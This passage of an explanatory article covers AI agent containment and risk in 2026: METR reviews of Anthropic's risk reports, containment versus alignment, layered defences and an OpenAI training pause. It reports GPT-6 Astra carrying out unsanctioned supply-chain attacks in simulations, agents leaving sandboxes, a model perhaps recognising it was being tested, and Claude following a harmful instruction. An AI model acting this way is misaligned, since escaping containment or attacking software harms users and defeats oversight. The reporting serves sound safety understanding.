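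Newer models don't always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install, which makes them a concern for any company whose agents handle its packages.

Developers have also become less confident. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

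METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning behind such estimates in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

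In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm undetected. It considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have a serious, hidden misalignment that affected all its behaviour. It also acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A safety argument that depends on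 limited capability must be rechecked for every new model.

### Containment, alignment and slower development

Anthropic advises builders to contain the agent first and then work on the model's behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American, speaking of companies that build such systems, "You have to be able to contain it." The case for starting with containment is that it limits harm whatever the cause.

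The weakness of isolation is that useful agents need access. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have disconnected its test environment from the outside world completely. That is realistic for many hacking tests. A coding agent can work offline with packages fetched in advance, but it still needs a model, and the company eventually has to run the agent's code.

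Some people therefore see alignment as the lasting solution. If models keep getting better at finding flaws, a boundary may eventually hold only when the agent doesn't try to cross it. Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave its sandbox, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour, although the size of the change is uncertain because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Even an aligned agent can follow a harmful instruction that looks legitimate, as Claude did in the February exercise.

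OpenAI combines the approaches in three layers: monitoring, alignment and security measures. The layers give the most protection when they fail for different reasons. If an agent tried to cross a boundary in 3% of runs and the boundary failed in 1% of those attempts, harm would occur in 0.03% of runs. But if the agent tries mainly when it has found a flaw, the boundary will fail much more often.

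The monitoring layer may be the furthest behind. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the AI companies quickly tightened their restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do. Weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and its response, which supports this view.

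Others want development to slow down until the safeguards catch up. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause over safety concerns and notes that OpenAI's use of the word "pacing" echoed a public letter from safety experts. OpenAI needed the time because many of its research workloads didn't yet meet the new security standard when it announced the pause.

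If only one company pauses, attackers may still get similar abilities elsewhere, because OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to have them soon. A coordinated slowdown would avoid part of this problem, but governments and competitors would have to agree on it and find ways to check compliance.

A software team can decide how quickly to give agents more access, even though it can't train the model it rents or choose when the next one appears. It should reconsider that pace whenever the model changes. For the 500 upgrades, it could start with five services whose patches people read in full, then move to 50 once someone has explained every alert. If a new model arrives halfway through, the team should go back to five services.
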